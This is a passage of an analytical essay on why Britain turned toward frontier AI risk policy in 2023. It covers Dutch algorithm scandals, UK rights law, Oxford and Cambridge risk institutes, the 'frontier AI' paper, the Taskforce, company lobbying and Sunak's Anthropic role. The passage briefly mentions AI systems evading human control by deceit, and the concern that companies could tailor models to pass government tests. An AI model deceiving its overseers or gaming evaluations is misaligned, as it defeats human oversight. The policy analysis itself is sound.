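A Dutch case from 2020 shows what a court could do with these rights when a government used an algorithm on its citizens. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a legal instrument for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. According to Asser Institute's *Curtailing the surveillance state* (2020), officials applied risk models to personal data from many public databases, and the system produced "risk alerts". They targeted poor and marginalised neighbourhoods, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*.

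Seven parties, including a human rights organisation, sued the Dutch state (ESCR-Net, *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, 2020). Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, warned the court in a brief of "significant potential threats to human rights", above all for the poorest (quoted by the American Society of International Law). The state answered that the legislation contained enough safeguards.

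On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The judges found that the law did not strike a fair balance between the benefit of catching fraud and the intrusion. They called it "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (translated in Bouter, 2020). A person cannot contest a risk score if neither she nor a judge can find out how the system produced it. Bouter, writing on a legal advice blog, considered the victory a sham in practice, but campaigners and the UN expert welcomed it.

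The decisive provision in the case was Article 8 of the Convention, though *Annotatie NJ 2020/386* (Dommering, 2020) also lists the EU Charter and Article 22 of the GDPR among those involved. The Convention belongs to the Council of Europe, not the EU, and Britain has been a party to it since the 1950s.

A larger scandal was emerging in the Netherlands at the same time. For years the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The rules were so rigid that parents who made a small mistake on a form could be told to repay the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Some families lost their homes. The authority used a risk model to choose which claims to check, and the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. In 2020 the data protection regulator found this discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair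 in January 2021, three months before the Commission published its draft AI Act.

The software was only one cause of this disaster. Parliament had written harsh rules, officials applied them mercilessly, and for years judges sided with the officials. But it was the kind of harm that legislators negotiating the AI Act had in mind, with identifiable victims and an automated score that played some part in the decisions. It also fitted the Commission's preference for regulating harms that had already happened. The scandal probably strengthened an approach that was already under way, since Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in 2019, before she took office as the Commission's president.

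### Britain's weaker guarantees

Britain has no single constitutional document, and British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for violating human dignity or any other right. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts, mostly against public bodies. If a statute breaches the Convention, a judge can declare the two incompatible, but the statute stays in force until Parliament changes it.

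While Britain belonged to the EU, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gave British judges stronger powers in areas that EU law covered. In 2015 the High Court used it to set aside part of an Act on storing communications data. One of the two MPs who brought that case, the Conservative David Davis, later became Brexit secretary and introduced the bill that removed the Charter from British law. The removal took effect at the end of 2020.

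The Netherlands shows why it is risky to explain this difference by a common continental tradition. The Dutch constitution forbids courts to test statutes against it, so the country has nothing like Germany's constitutional review. But Dutch courts can set aside a statute that conflicts with a treaty, and the Hague judges used this power to rule that the SyRI rules were not binding. A judge in London who found the same fault in an Act of Parliament could only have issued a declaration of incompatibility, which would have left the Act in force. By 2021, the Netherlands, Germany and France shared EU law far more than they shared a legal philosophy.

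Britain's constitution also made a single AI law awkward to write. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health and education policy, while Westminster controls data protection. Roberts and colleagues argue that a law across all sectors would have had to rest on powers Westminster had kept, win the devolved governments' consent, or break the convention of seeking that consent. This helps explain why, in 2018, ministers agreed with the Lords that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate and left each regulator to deal with AI in its own field. The data protection regulator produced guidance on auditing AI, but the equality regulator published no AI guidance before 2022.

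### Testing the explanation against Britain

There is little evidence that British courts and regulators were less concerned with rights before 2023, which counts against the idea that weaker legal rights led British ministers towards frontier risk. In August 2020, six months after the SyRI judgment, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had objected to cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a police watchlist. The judges relied on the same article of the Convention as the Dutch court had in SyRI. They held that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. They also found that the force had breached equality law by not doing enough to learn whether the software was biased by race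 or sex.

The ruling did not ban the technology, and the judges rejected Bridges's argument that the police had used it disproportionately. In a typically British response, the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police, issued national guidance on live facial recognition in 2022. Roberts and colleagues cite it as an example of how quickly sector rules can adapt without a new statute. They add that such guidance protects people only as well as the legislation behind it.

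Britain had its own algorithm scandal that same month. After school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had predicted, and nearly 40 per cent of them were lowered. Students protested outside the education ministry, and the government abandoned the adjusted grades within days. As in the Dutch cases, an automated judgement had harmed identifiable people, and ministers had to deal with it in public. But the scandal did not lead to an AI law or any noticeable interest in the risk of extinction.

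Britain also kept the GDPR, which the withdrawal legislation turned into domestic law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22* explains that lawyers have called the amended version the "UK GDPR" since 1 January 2021. Better Regulation's *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives the British wording of the rule on automated decisions, which differs mainly in replacing "Union or Member State law" with "domestic law". Throughout 2023, data law gave a job applicant rejected by software almost the same protection in Britain as in France.

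The timing is just as hard to explain by law alone. The Charter lost its force in Britain at the end of 2020, yet the British government's stated concerns stayed close to the Commission's for more than two years afterwards. It is also difficult to name a 2023 decision that depended on the Charter's absence. Legal tradition and the EU's powers together explain where the continent started much better than they explain Britain's sudden turn.

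The law may still have made Sunak's turn easier. Brussels had an unfinished bill, a binding Charter and a reputation to protect. In September 2023 von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe had become "the global pioneer of citizens' rights in the digital world" and offered the AI Act as a blueprint for other countries, as reported in The Next Web's *EU president* (2023). The Commission would have put all this at risk by changing its main concern that year. Sunak had only a white paper of principles without legal force, so he could change emphasis with little difficulty, though this does not explain the direction he chose.

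British law on automated decisions eventually moved away from the EU's. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, and the change took effect on 5 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026). Under the EU rule, a firm may leave a significant decision entirely to software only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A British firm now needs one of these grounds mainly when it uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

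Under the amended British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, firms must still tell people about automated decisions and let them respond, reach a human and contest the result. But a minister can now define "meaningful human involvement" by regulation, with Parliament's approval, and so change which decisions these safeguards cover. *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, by the international law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the 2026 changes as the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

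Britain's data protection reforms came too late to have caused what happened in 2023, but ministers had wanted lighter data rules since before they took up frontier risk, and they kept seeking them afterwards. In 2021 the government consulted on abolishing Article 22, and it dropped the idea the following year after most respondents objected. EU law still limited how far ministers could go. British firms depend on a Commission decision that Britain protects personal data adequately, without which data could not flow freely from the EU. Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live* reports that concern about losing this decision kept the government from a more sweeping overhaul.

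## How far did Oxford, Cambridge and effective-altruist networks move Whitehall?

Continental law and the limits on EU powers don't explain why Sunak's ministers moved towards extreme risk in particular. A popular explanation is the influence of a few research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and effort available and funds much of the research on existential risk. Researchers in this network developed the frontier-risk framing years before ministers adopted it, and in 2023 they gave the government its preferred term and some of its staff. There is much less evidence that they caused Sunak to change policy in the first place.

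### The institutes

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. James Martin, who had made his money in computing, gave the university more than £70 million that year, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of the gift paid for FHI's first three years, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Three more institutes followed.

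| Institute | Dates | Who started or first led it | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | 2005 to 2024 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Martin's gift at first; later mainly Open Philanthropy, an effective-altruist grantmaker |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | Since 2012 | Huw Price, philosopher; Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype; Martin Rees, astronomer | Includes over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022 |
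| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), Cambridge | Since 2016 | Huw Price and Stephen Cave, philosophers | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), first at Oxford | Since 2017; independent since 2021 | Allan Dafoe, political scientist | FHI's budget at first |

FHI was short of money for its first decade. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that early on it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its first major project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, ran from 2006 to 2008 on EU money. AI became a main subject around 2011, after the AI chapter of Bostrom's draft book on existential risk outgrew the rest. He published the expanded chapter in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, and donors then gave much more. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving)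 gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was the largest Oxford's philosophy faculty had ever received. At its peak, FHI had about 40 staff.

CSER had three well-known founders, whom the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* describes as a philosopher, a software engineer and a scientist. They announced the centre in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a post written for effective altruists nine months later. The grants listed in the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* are much smaller than FHI's. CSER's first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had previously run FHI's administration. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause, as did Hogarth.

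These scholars turned existential risk into an academic subject. They surveyed AI researchers on when machines might match people and how bad the consequences could be, and modelled how a race between developers might lead them to neglect safety. In 2018 FHI and outside researchers published a report on malicious uses of AI. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, later co-founded Anthropic.

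The researchers also had access to politicians. Sandberg lists eight FHI colleagues who presented to the British Parliament, and several junior researchers worked on secondment in government as technology policy advisers. The pandemic made officials more interested in rare disasters, and in 2021 a London think tank published *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks that FHI staff helped write. The Paymaster General, a government minister, praised it in a speech. That year Boris Johnson quoted the FHI philosopher Toby Ord at the United Nations, though the speech was about climate change.

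The National AI Strategy, also published in 2021, ended with a proposal for work on catastrophic risks. The institutes may deserve some credit for that proposal. But ten months later ministers told regulators to set hypothetical risks aside, so the researchers did not have enough influence by then to change the main policy.

FHI was also shrinking by then. In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money, after years of friction over paperwork and procedure. In late 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The best-known institute was therefore at its weakest when British policy changed. Many of the people it had trained were already working at GovAI, AI companies and other non-profits.

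### "Frontier AI", from a paper to a government team

The term "frontier AI" is the clearest case of an idea passing from this network into government. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, used it for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control by deceit.

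They argued that such models needed rules of their own for three reasons:

- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release.
- Once a model is in wide use, developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing it.
- A model can spread quickly through theft, copying or open release, after which no one can recall it.

Rules that apply only when someone puts a model to a particular use would come too late for most of this. The paper therefore proposed safety standards for both development and deployment. It also proposed registration and reporting requirements, so that regulators could see what companies were building, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. The paper acknowledged that its definition was too imprecise for a law. It avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU's draft AI Act already gave it a meaning.

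The paper had 24 authors. Markus Anderljung of GovAI led it with five others, two from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind. Other contributors came from CSER, Microsoft, universities and American think tanks. Three of the six lead authors, Anderljung, Jade Leung and Jess Whittlestone, had worked together on *Future Proof* two years earlier. Leung had also been part of FHI's governance programme when it began in 2017. By 2023 she was at OpenAI, and later became AISI's chief technology officer.

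Later that month OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. On 7 September the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The paper's introduction had referred to severe risks "to public safety and global security". Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reports that the September press release promised a particular focus on systems that pose significant risks to public safety and global security. Such similar wording two months later suggests that someone in the department had seen the paper or something derived from it.

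It is harder to say whether officials took the word from the scholars or from the companies. Ritchie and colleagues, who wrote their history of British policy at GovAI, mention the paper, the industry forum and the Taskforce's new name within a few lines. They do not claim that the paper led to the other two, though they had good reason to if they could. Employees of OpenAI and DeepMind also helped write the paper, so the institutes and the companies are not really separate explanations of where the word came from.

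Officials changed the meaning of "frontier AI" when they adopted the term. "Frontier AI Regulation" included danger in its definition. The government's October 2023 definition required only that a general-purpose model match or exceed the best models of the day. The paper had suggested a similar practical test, because nobody could predict which models would turn out to be dangerous. Officials also called these models "general-purpose", a term the researchers had avoided.

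Ministers did not adopt the registration, reporting duties and licences that the paper proposed, but the concept suited them. Supporters of frontier regulation argued that governments could regulate only a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies alone. This let a government committed to light rules take extreme risk seriously without reopening its policy for the rest of the industry. Critics replied that the idea would concentrate power and direct effort towards speculative national security risks.

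The paper cannot have started the shift in British policy, because it appeared six weeks after Sunak and the three chief executives put their names to a statement mentioning "existential threats". By then Sunak had also announced the summit and chosen Hogarth. The paper gave officials a term and a rationale for a policy they had already begun.

### Posts and grants

The Taskforce also drew people from the network. By September it had recruited researchers with experience at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, three American organisations that work on the dangers of advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety had issued the extinction statement in May. Other recruits came from DeepMind and Microsoft.

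The Taskforce also named seven members of an external advisory board. Three were national security officials, including the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. One was a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The other three were the American AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was helping to organise the summit for Sunak.

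Shortly before the summit, The Citizens, a non-profit group of journalists, examined the backgrounds of four people connected with the Taskforce and made specific findings about their money and previous posts.

| Person | Role in 2023 | Links that The Citizens documented |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and lived with its executive director |
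| David Krueger, Cambridge | Consultant on the research programme | About $2.3 million from effective-altruist funders |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | His institute, Mila, received $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy, in a grant that Krueger helped to obtain, and $10 million from Google |
| Matt Clifford | Advisory board; Sunak's joint representative for the summit | Two founders of DeepMind had invested in his company; no tie to effective altruism |

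Byline Times published a short version as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The article added that Christiano sat on the board of Ought, which took $5 million in 2022 from a fund belonging to FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been effective altruism's most famous donor, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The FTX grant embarrassed the movement, but it is not evidence of why Sunak changed his policy.

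The Citizens claimed that an analysis of the people behind the summit "makes clear" that distant risks were on its agenda instead of immediate harms because of the combined influence of large technology companies and effective altruism. Politico had already published a similar charge. Byline Times refers readers to Politico for concerns about the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano co-founded, and about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI agenda.

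The official reply dealt with procedure. The Taskforce's first progress report said that all appointments would comply with the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. A press release of 18 October said that Hogarth and the department had a responsibility to identify and address any conflicts of interest he had. The Citizens asked the department what this meant in practice for the other members, and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but it did not respond.

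Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, told Politico's technology podcast that the summit had to concentrate on frontier AI because international discussions had not yet produced in-depth work solely on that subject. *AI Safety Summit*, by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies automated decisions, objected that plenty of well-resourced organisations already worked on frontier and catastrophic risks, often with ties to leading technologists and their companies. Both could be right, since Donelan was talking about intergovernmental discussions, while AlgorithmWatch was talking about research and campaigning.

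### What the links show

The Citizens found a real conflict of interest. The government chose ARC as a partner for its technical work, and ARC's co-founder, Christiano, sat on the advisory board of the body that worked with it. ARC had also received extensive funding from effective-altruist sources, and its advisers included Holden Karnofsky, an Open Philanthropy executive who had lived with Christiano. The department should have explained how it handled the conflict, whether or not the conflict affected any decision.

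The wider claim, that such people put extinction on Sunak's agenda, does not follow from their biographies. The Taskforce announced Christiano's and Krueger's roles on 7 September, months after Sunak had taken up the subject and announced the summit. The Citizens cite no meeting, memo or draft showing that either researcher changed ministers' plans. An earlier private conversation is possible, but the two investigations would need evidence of one to support the claim.

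The reporting also documented fewer effective altruists than its language suggests. The report mentions several adherents and gives details for two. It describes Clifford, who was closest to Downing Street, as a man with ties to DeepMind and to Dominic Cummings, Johnson's former chief adviser. Those ties may have mattered a great deal, but they are not ties to effective altruism. Byline Times also wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the $2.3 million. Grants to academics normally pay for students, staff and computing rather than adding to the professor's own income, and the longer report says only that he received the funding.

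A more basic problem with inferring motives from grants is that, in the summer of 2023, few people outside the companies knew how to test a language model for dangerous abilities, and effective-altruist donors had paid for much of the field. Any government that wanted such tests quickly would have hired from the companies, the non-profits these donors funded, or both. One would therefore expect to find their former staff on the Taskforce even if the movement had never lobbied a minister.

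The money still mattered. For more than a decade philanthropists had paid people to think about a problem that governments ignored, so when a prime minister became interested, specialists were available with definitions, test methods and a list of concerns. Nobody had developed a comparable group ready to run a government laboratory on, say, biased hiring software. The donors probably had more effect on what the Taskforce did after June than on the decision to give it a new purpose.

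Accounts of the network's influence should be discounted somewhat, because its members and its critics both have reasons to make it look large. The Future of Humanity Institute said in its closing statement that government agencies were among the bodies that had taken up its once marginal topics. Sandberg warns readers that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough discloses that the magazine that published his article receives money from Open Philanthropy. The Citizens wanted attention for present harms, and a story about a small group with rich backers served that aim better than one about a prime minister who became alarmed in the spring and changed his mind.

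### What else the institutes worked on

These researchers were never interested only in the apocalypse, though critics often described them that way. One of the most cited findings from FHI's circle was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation put 47 per cent of jobs at risk. FHI researchers also wrote about truthful AI and about whether scientists should have to publish statements of the harm their work might do. Eric Drexler, a senior member of FHI, argued that much AI safety research was wrong to picture future systems as single agents with goals of their own. LCFI's researchers have studied race and gender bias in AI, and its founding grant came from a general research charity with no particular interest in extinction.

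Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the risks of current systems "should be urgently addressed" and that frontier rules should be one part of a broader policy. Seger (2024) pointed out that ordinary commercial AI was already causing harm through discriminatory decisions, breaches of privacy and lost jobs. That paper, *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*, was a briefing for a meeting that GovAI held with the think tank Demos in January 2024. Government leaders attended, which shows that GovAI had access, but the main decisions had been made months earlier.

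Ministers could therefore have taken advice on jobs, bias or research ethics from the same scholars, but they chose the work on severe harm from the most advanced models. If the scholars had been directing policy, it would probably have reflected more of their other concerns and included the regulation that many of them wanted.

### Why London was easier to influence than Brussels

Institutions in continental Europe also knew about this research. The EU funded FHI's first major project, and the European Research Council later gave FHI 2 million euros to study decisions under deep uncertainty. Bostrom and CSER co-founder Huw Price took part in a biosecurity workshop at the German foreign ministry in 2014. Dafoe addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Bostrom also spoke with Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act.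 From 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, lobbied in Brussels for the Act to cover general-purpose systems.

Britain and the continent probably differed mainly in what their governments could offer someone who came to them with an idea. The continent also lacked a cluster of institutes on the scale of those in Oxford and Cambridge, which are about an hour by train from Whitehall.

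In London a researcher had to convince very few people. Sunak could announce a summit and redirect a team without passing a new law, and the head of that team reported to him. The government's official advisers were also changing. The AI Council, an independent expert committee that had advised ministers since 2019, held its last meeting on 21 June 2023, according to Seger, the month Hogarth was appointed. In Brussels a change to the AI Act needed agreement between the Commission, a majority of the European Parliament and enough of the 27 member states. By June 2023 they had been arguing over the text for two years.

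The British government was also hiring specialists in dangerous capabilities. The Taskforce called itself a "startup inside government" and promised public researchers resources like those at an AI company. Its first recruits could decide which tests to run and which outside groups to work with. The Commission had no comparable laboratory in 2023, so these specialists could lobby in Brussels or comment on a draft, but they could not join a team there that tested frontier models.

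Some of these advantages existed long before 2023. A British prime minister could have set up a small technical team in 2015 or 2019, when FHI was already nearby in Oxford, but none did. Easy access to Whitehall also helped others who wanted to influence policy, including the AI companies. The institutes helped make Britain's turn towards AI risk possible by preparing the arguments and training many of the people, but they do not explain why it happened in the spring of 2023.

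The network's ideas did better in Brussels than its critics or members usually acknowledge. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested that regulators might first identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. EU negotiators added a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Ritchie and colleagues report that the negotiators initially set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (the arithmetic done in training), which only a handful of models exceeded at the time. Anderljung and colleagues' paper may not have been the source, since British officials had considered measuring compute in March and American officials used a similar test in October. But the EU turned the idea into legal duties for developers, whereas Britain hired the researchers and adopted their term "frontier".

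## What difference did DeepMind's London base and the AI companies make?

AI companies could offer Sunak warnings from the people building the models and access to the models themselves, while the research institutes could offer neither. Some of the warnings apparently reached Downing Street months before the summit, so they are more likely to have triggered his turn than anything that happened in Oxford or Cambridge. Company influence is a weaker explanation of why Britain passed no AI law, because ministers had opposed one since 2018. French and German ministers also listened closely to AI companies, but mostly heard about the cost of regulation.

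### A British company with an American owner

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In 2011, Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded Cambridge's centre on existential risk, was an early investor. London therefore had a leading AI company whose founders had worried about extinction for more than a decade before a British prime minister mentioned the risk.

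Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, and hardly anyone in Westminster noticed. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, found only one mention of DeepMind in Parliament that year, in a Lords debate on research spending months after the sale. In a 2018 essay called "AI nationalism", Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, or should even buy the company back. In 2023 Sunak put him in charge of the Taskforce.

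Ministers still counted DeepMind as British when they boasted about the country's standing in AI. Michelle Donelan said in November 2023 that Britain was "among the top three nations in the world for AI", a claim that depended heavily on DeepMind. Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2 per cent with the company and 1.9 per cent without it, according to *Financial Times* figures cited by the AI Now Institute. Britain had 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity, less than Italy or Finland, and DeepMind had given access to computing power as a reason for selling to Google.

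Dunn (2026) argues in *The silent coup*, an investigation for the *New Statesman*, that the sale of DeepMind left Sunak with "no choice" but to make Britain a convener of discussions, since it had no large models of its own. This goes too far, because the EU institutions had no leading AI company either, and they wrote a law. But DeepMind did make Britain more believable as a host, because one of the world's three leading laboratories was based in London and Sunak could invite its head.

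### Warnings in Downing Street

Dunn interviewed dozens of officials, advisers and technologists, most of them anonymously, and describes how Henry de Zoete brought the AI companies' warnings to the British government. De Zoete had worked on the campaign to leave the EU and, in Silicon Valley, with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Soon after joining Downing Street in 2022, he told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had recently warned American officials at the White House that they could not fully explain how their own models behaved or say how dangerous the models might be. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

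In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing deepfake of his own voice. Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. Dunn gives only the year for that briefing, so it may have come after Sunak first publicly acknowledged such a threat.

This evidence includes a named adviser, a briefing and the prime minister's presence, which the evidence for the institutes lacked. The timing is a weakness, though. If the dates are right, Sunak had already met Altman when his government published a white paper in March that barely mentioned extreme risks. Either the warnings took time to change policy, or they became politically usable only after the public alarm that spring.

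By May, Sunak may have been more eager to discuss the danger than the companies were. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of his meeting with the three chief executives, who recalled a polite discussion of economic opportunities until Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed the extinction statement. But that statement came out six days later, so either Sunak knew about it in advance or the two sources conflated separate events.

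Eighteen months later, in November 2024, Hassabis addressed Keir Starmer's cabinet, which was struggling with budget cuts after its first months in office. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, introduced him. By Dunn's account, Hassabis described AI "not as a problem for government, but a solution", saying that language models would bring growth and take over much of the civil service's administrative work. Case remembered ministers thinking, "This is the way out of this problem." Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, also asked Hassabis to "sense check" the government's AI policy, according to The Citizens' *Starmer’s race to AI-fy public services* (2025).

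Hassabis could believe without contradiction that AI is both very dangerous and very useful, as many people in his industry do. But the 2024 meeting suggests that DeepMind's access was not enough to produce the frontier-risk framing. Starmer's ministers, to whom Hassabis had at least as much access as to Sunak's, came away enthusiastic about savings. Each government seems to have taken from his views what it needed at the time.

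### Models for the testers

In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". His officials were still working out what this meant. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would have let them test the models much more deeply than they could by typing in questions. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then want the same. TIME reports that officials dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it.

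The two sides compromised. Government staff would test the models on the companies' computers, and the companies would not log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves. Some researchers feared that a company could otherwise watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. The testers would keep classified information out of the models. For example, they could ask for help with a harmless virus, because a model that gives expert advice on that could also give it on a dangerous one.

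AISI's access to models was uneven at first but had improved by 2026. Politico reported in spring 2024 that neither OpenAI nor Meta had yet let the institute test its next models before release. OpenAI had been part of Sunak's deal, but Meta had not. By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models that the companies had not yet released. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, AISI was later the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess the safety of Claude Mythos, a model the company had judged too dangerous to release.

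OpenAI announced in late June 2023 that its first office abroad would be in London, and Anthropic opened one there too. Ministers may have hoped for such investment when they courted the companies, but DeepMind had made London a good place to hire AI researchers, which gave both companies a simpler reason to come.

### The capture argument

Critics of Sunak's policy suspected a form of regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the industry it is supposed to control. In their view, companies talked about distant catastrophes so that ministers would neglect rules that could be enforced now against biased hiring software or the misuse of personal data. They argued that the warnings also advertised how powerful the companies' products were.

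The best evidence that companies said one thing in public and another to legislators comes from Brussels, where they faced an actual law. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counts 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups 12 and academics one. The group also obtained internal documents:

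- Microsoft told the Commission in March that rules should target risky applications and leave the underlying technology alone, as OpenAI had argued shortly before it released ChatGPT.
- Microsoft later asked legislators to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that companies had not put on the market.
- Google wanted duties only for the most capable models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses".
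- Meta sent national governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles.

Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the threat. That same month, he and Hassabis signed the extinction statement. OpenAI and Google were warning the public about their most advanced models while trying to weaken a binding law on those models. Meeting counts show who had access but not who changed a minister's mind. The documents, however, leave little doubt that the companies wanted a weaker law.

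In this lobbying, however, the companies complained about cost and feasibility, and argued that the danger came from how customers used a model. They did not rely on talk of extinction. A legislator who believed that a model could be dangerous before anyone used it would have found the argument about customers hard to accept, so fear of frontier risk strengthened the case for the rules the companies were resisting.

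Companies also disagreed about whether to raise the subject. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's chief lobbyist, objected to Sunak's emphasis on safety. In Dunn's account, a former official remembers him saying, "You're putting people off AI." Meta would have had good reason to join in if talk of catastrophe had been a reliable way to avoid regulation.

Defenders of the companies point out that their warnings invited oversight and came before the summit. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed officials before anyone had proposed one. Altman asked the United States Senate in May 2023 to set up a licensing agency, and employees of OpenAI and DeepMind helped write the July paper on regulating frontier AI. This is a fair reply to the charge that the warnings were only a distraction, but it is weaker evidence that the companies would have accepted strict rules. British ministers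 never tested whether they would. Asking for regulation in general does not commit a company to anything specific, and a large company can afford a licence more easily than its smaller rivals can.

Capture is a more convincing explanation of events in Britain after June 2023. Once AISI's work depended on voluntary access, officials had a strong reason not to antagonise the companies. TIME reports that they considered friendly relations far more important than winning the argument over weights. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told the magazine that such a relationship is hard to avoid "if you're in a purely voluntary regime". The AI Now Institute had warned that AISI might end up providing voluntary services to large incumbents. A law requiring access would have removed much of this dependence, but it was harder to propose one while officials needed to stay on good terms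 with the companies.

### Sunak's job at Anthropic

Sunak left office in July 2024. In 2025 he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic, and he also took an advisory role at Microsoft. Former British ministers had to seek advice from a committee before accepting such jobs. Its letter, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025), set these conditions for the Anthropic post:

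- He must not use privileged information from his time in office, with no time limit.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the government for Anthropic or contact it on the company's behalf.
- For the same two years, he must not advise Anthropic on British government contracts, and must keep to strategy, economics and geopolitics in ways that did not conflict with his time as prime minister.

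The two-year limits ran out in July 2026. Sunak said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments concluded that nobody could reasonably see Sunak's job at Anthropic as a reward for decisions he made in office. He had met the company once, at the roundtable in May 2023, though he may also have come across its staff at larger events. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic, and the company approached him only after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. The committee relied on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told it, and it accepted that some of his policies could be seen as benefiting Anthropic.

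Accepting a job in 2025 is poor evidence of what someone wanted in 2023. The appointment raises a reasonable concern about the future, since a prime minister who expects such offers may hesitate to offend the companies likely to make them. But this concern applies to any powerful industry, and it doesn't explain why a prime minister would emphasise extinction over some other theme. Clegg had also moved from high office to a technology company, but he wanted ministers to talk less about danger.

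### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the November paper

France and Germany had AI companies to protect, but these were challengers. Mistral, which started in Paris in spring 2023, had 22 employees when Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) described its lobbying. SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha, a German start-up. Both start-ups hoped to sell large models, and the European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act would have imposed duties on them before they had much income to pay for compliance.

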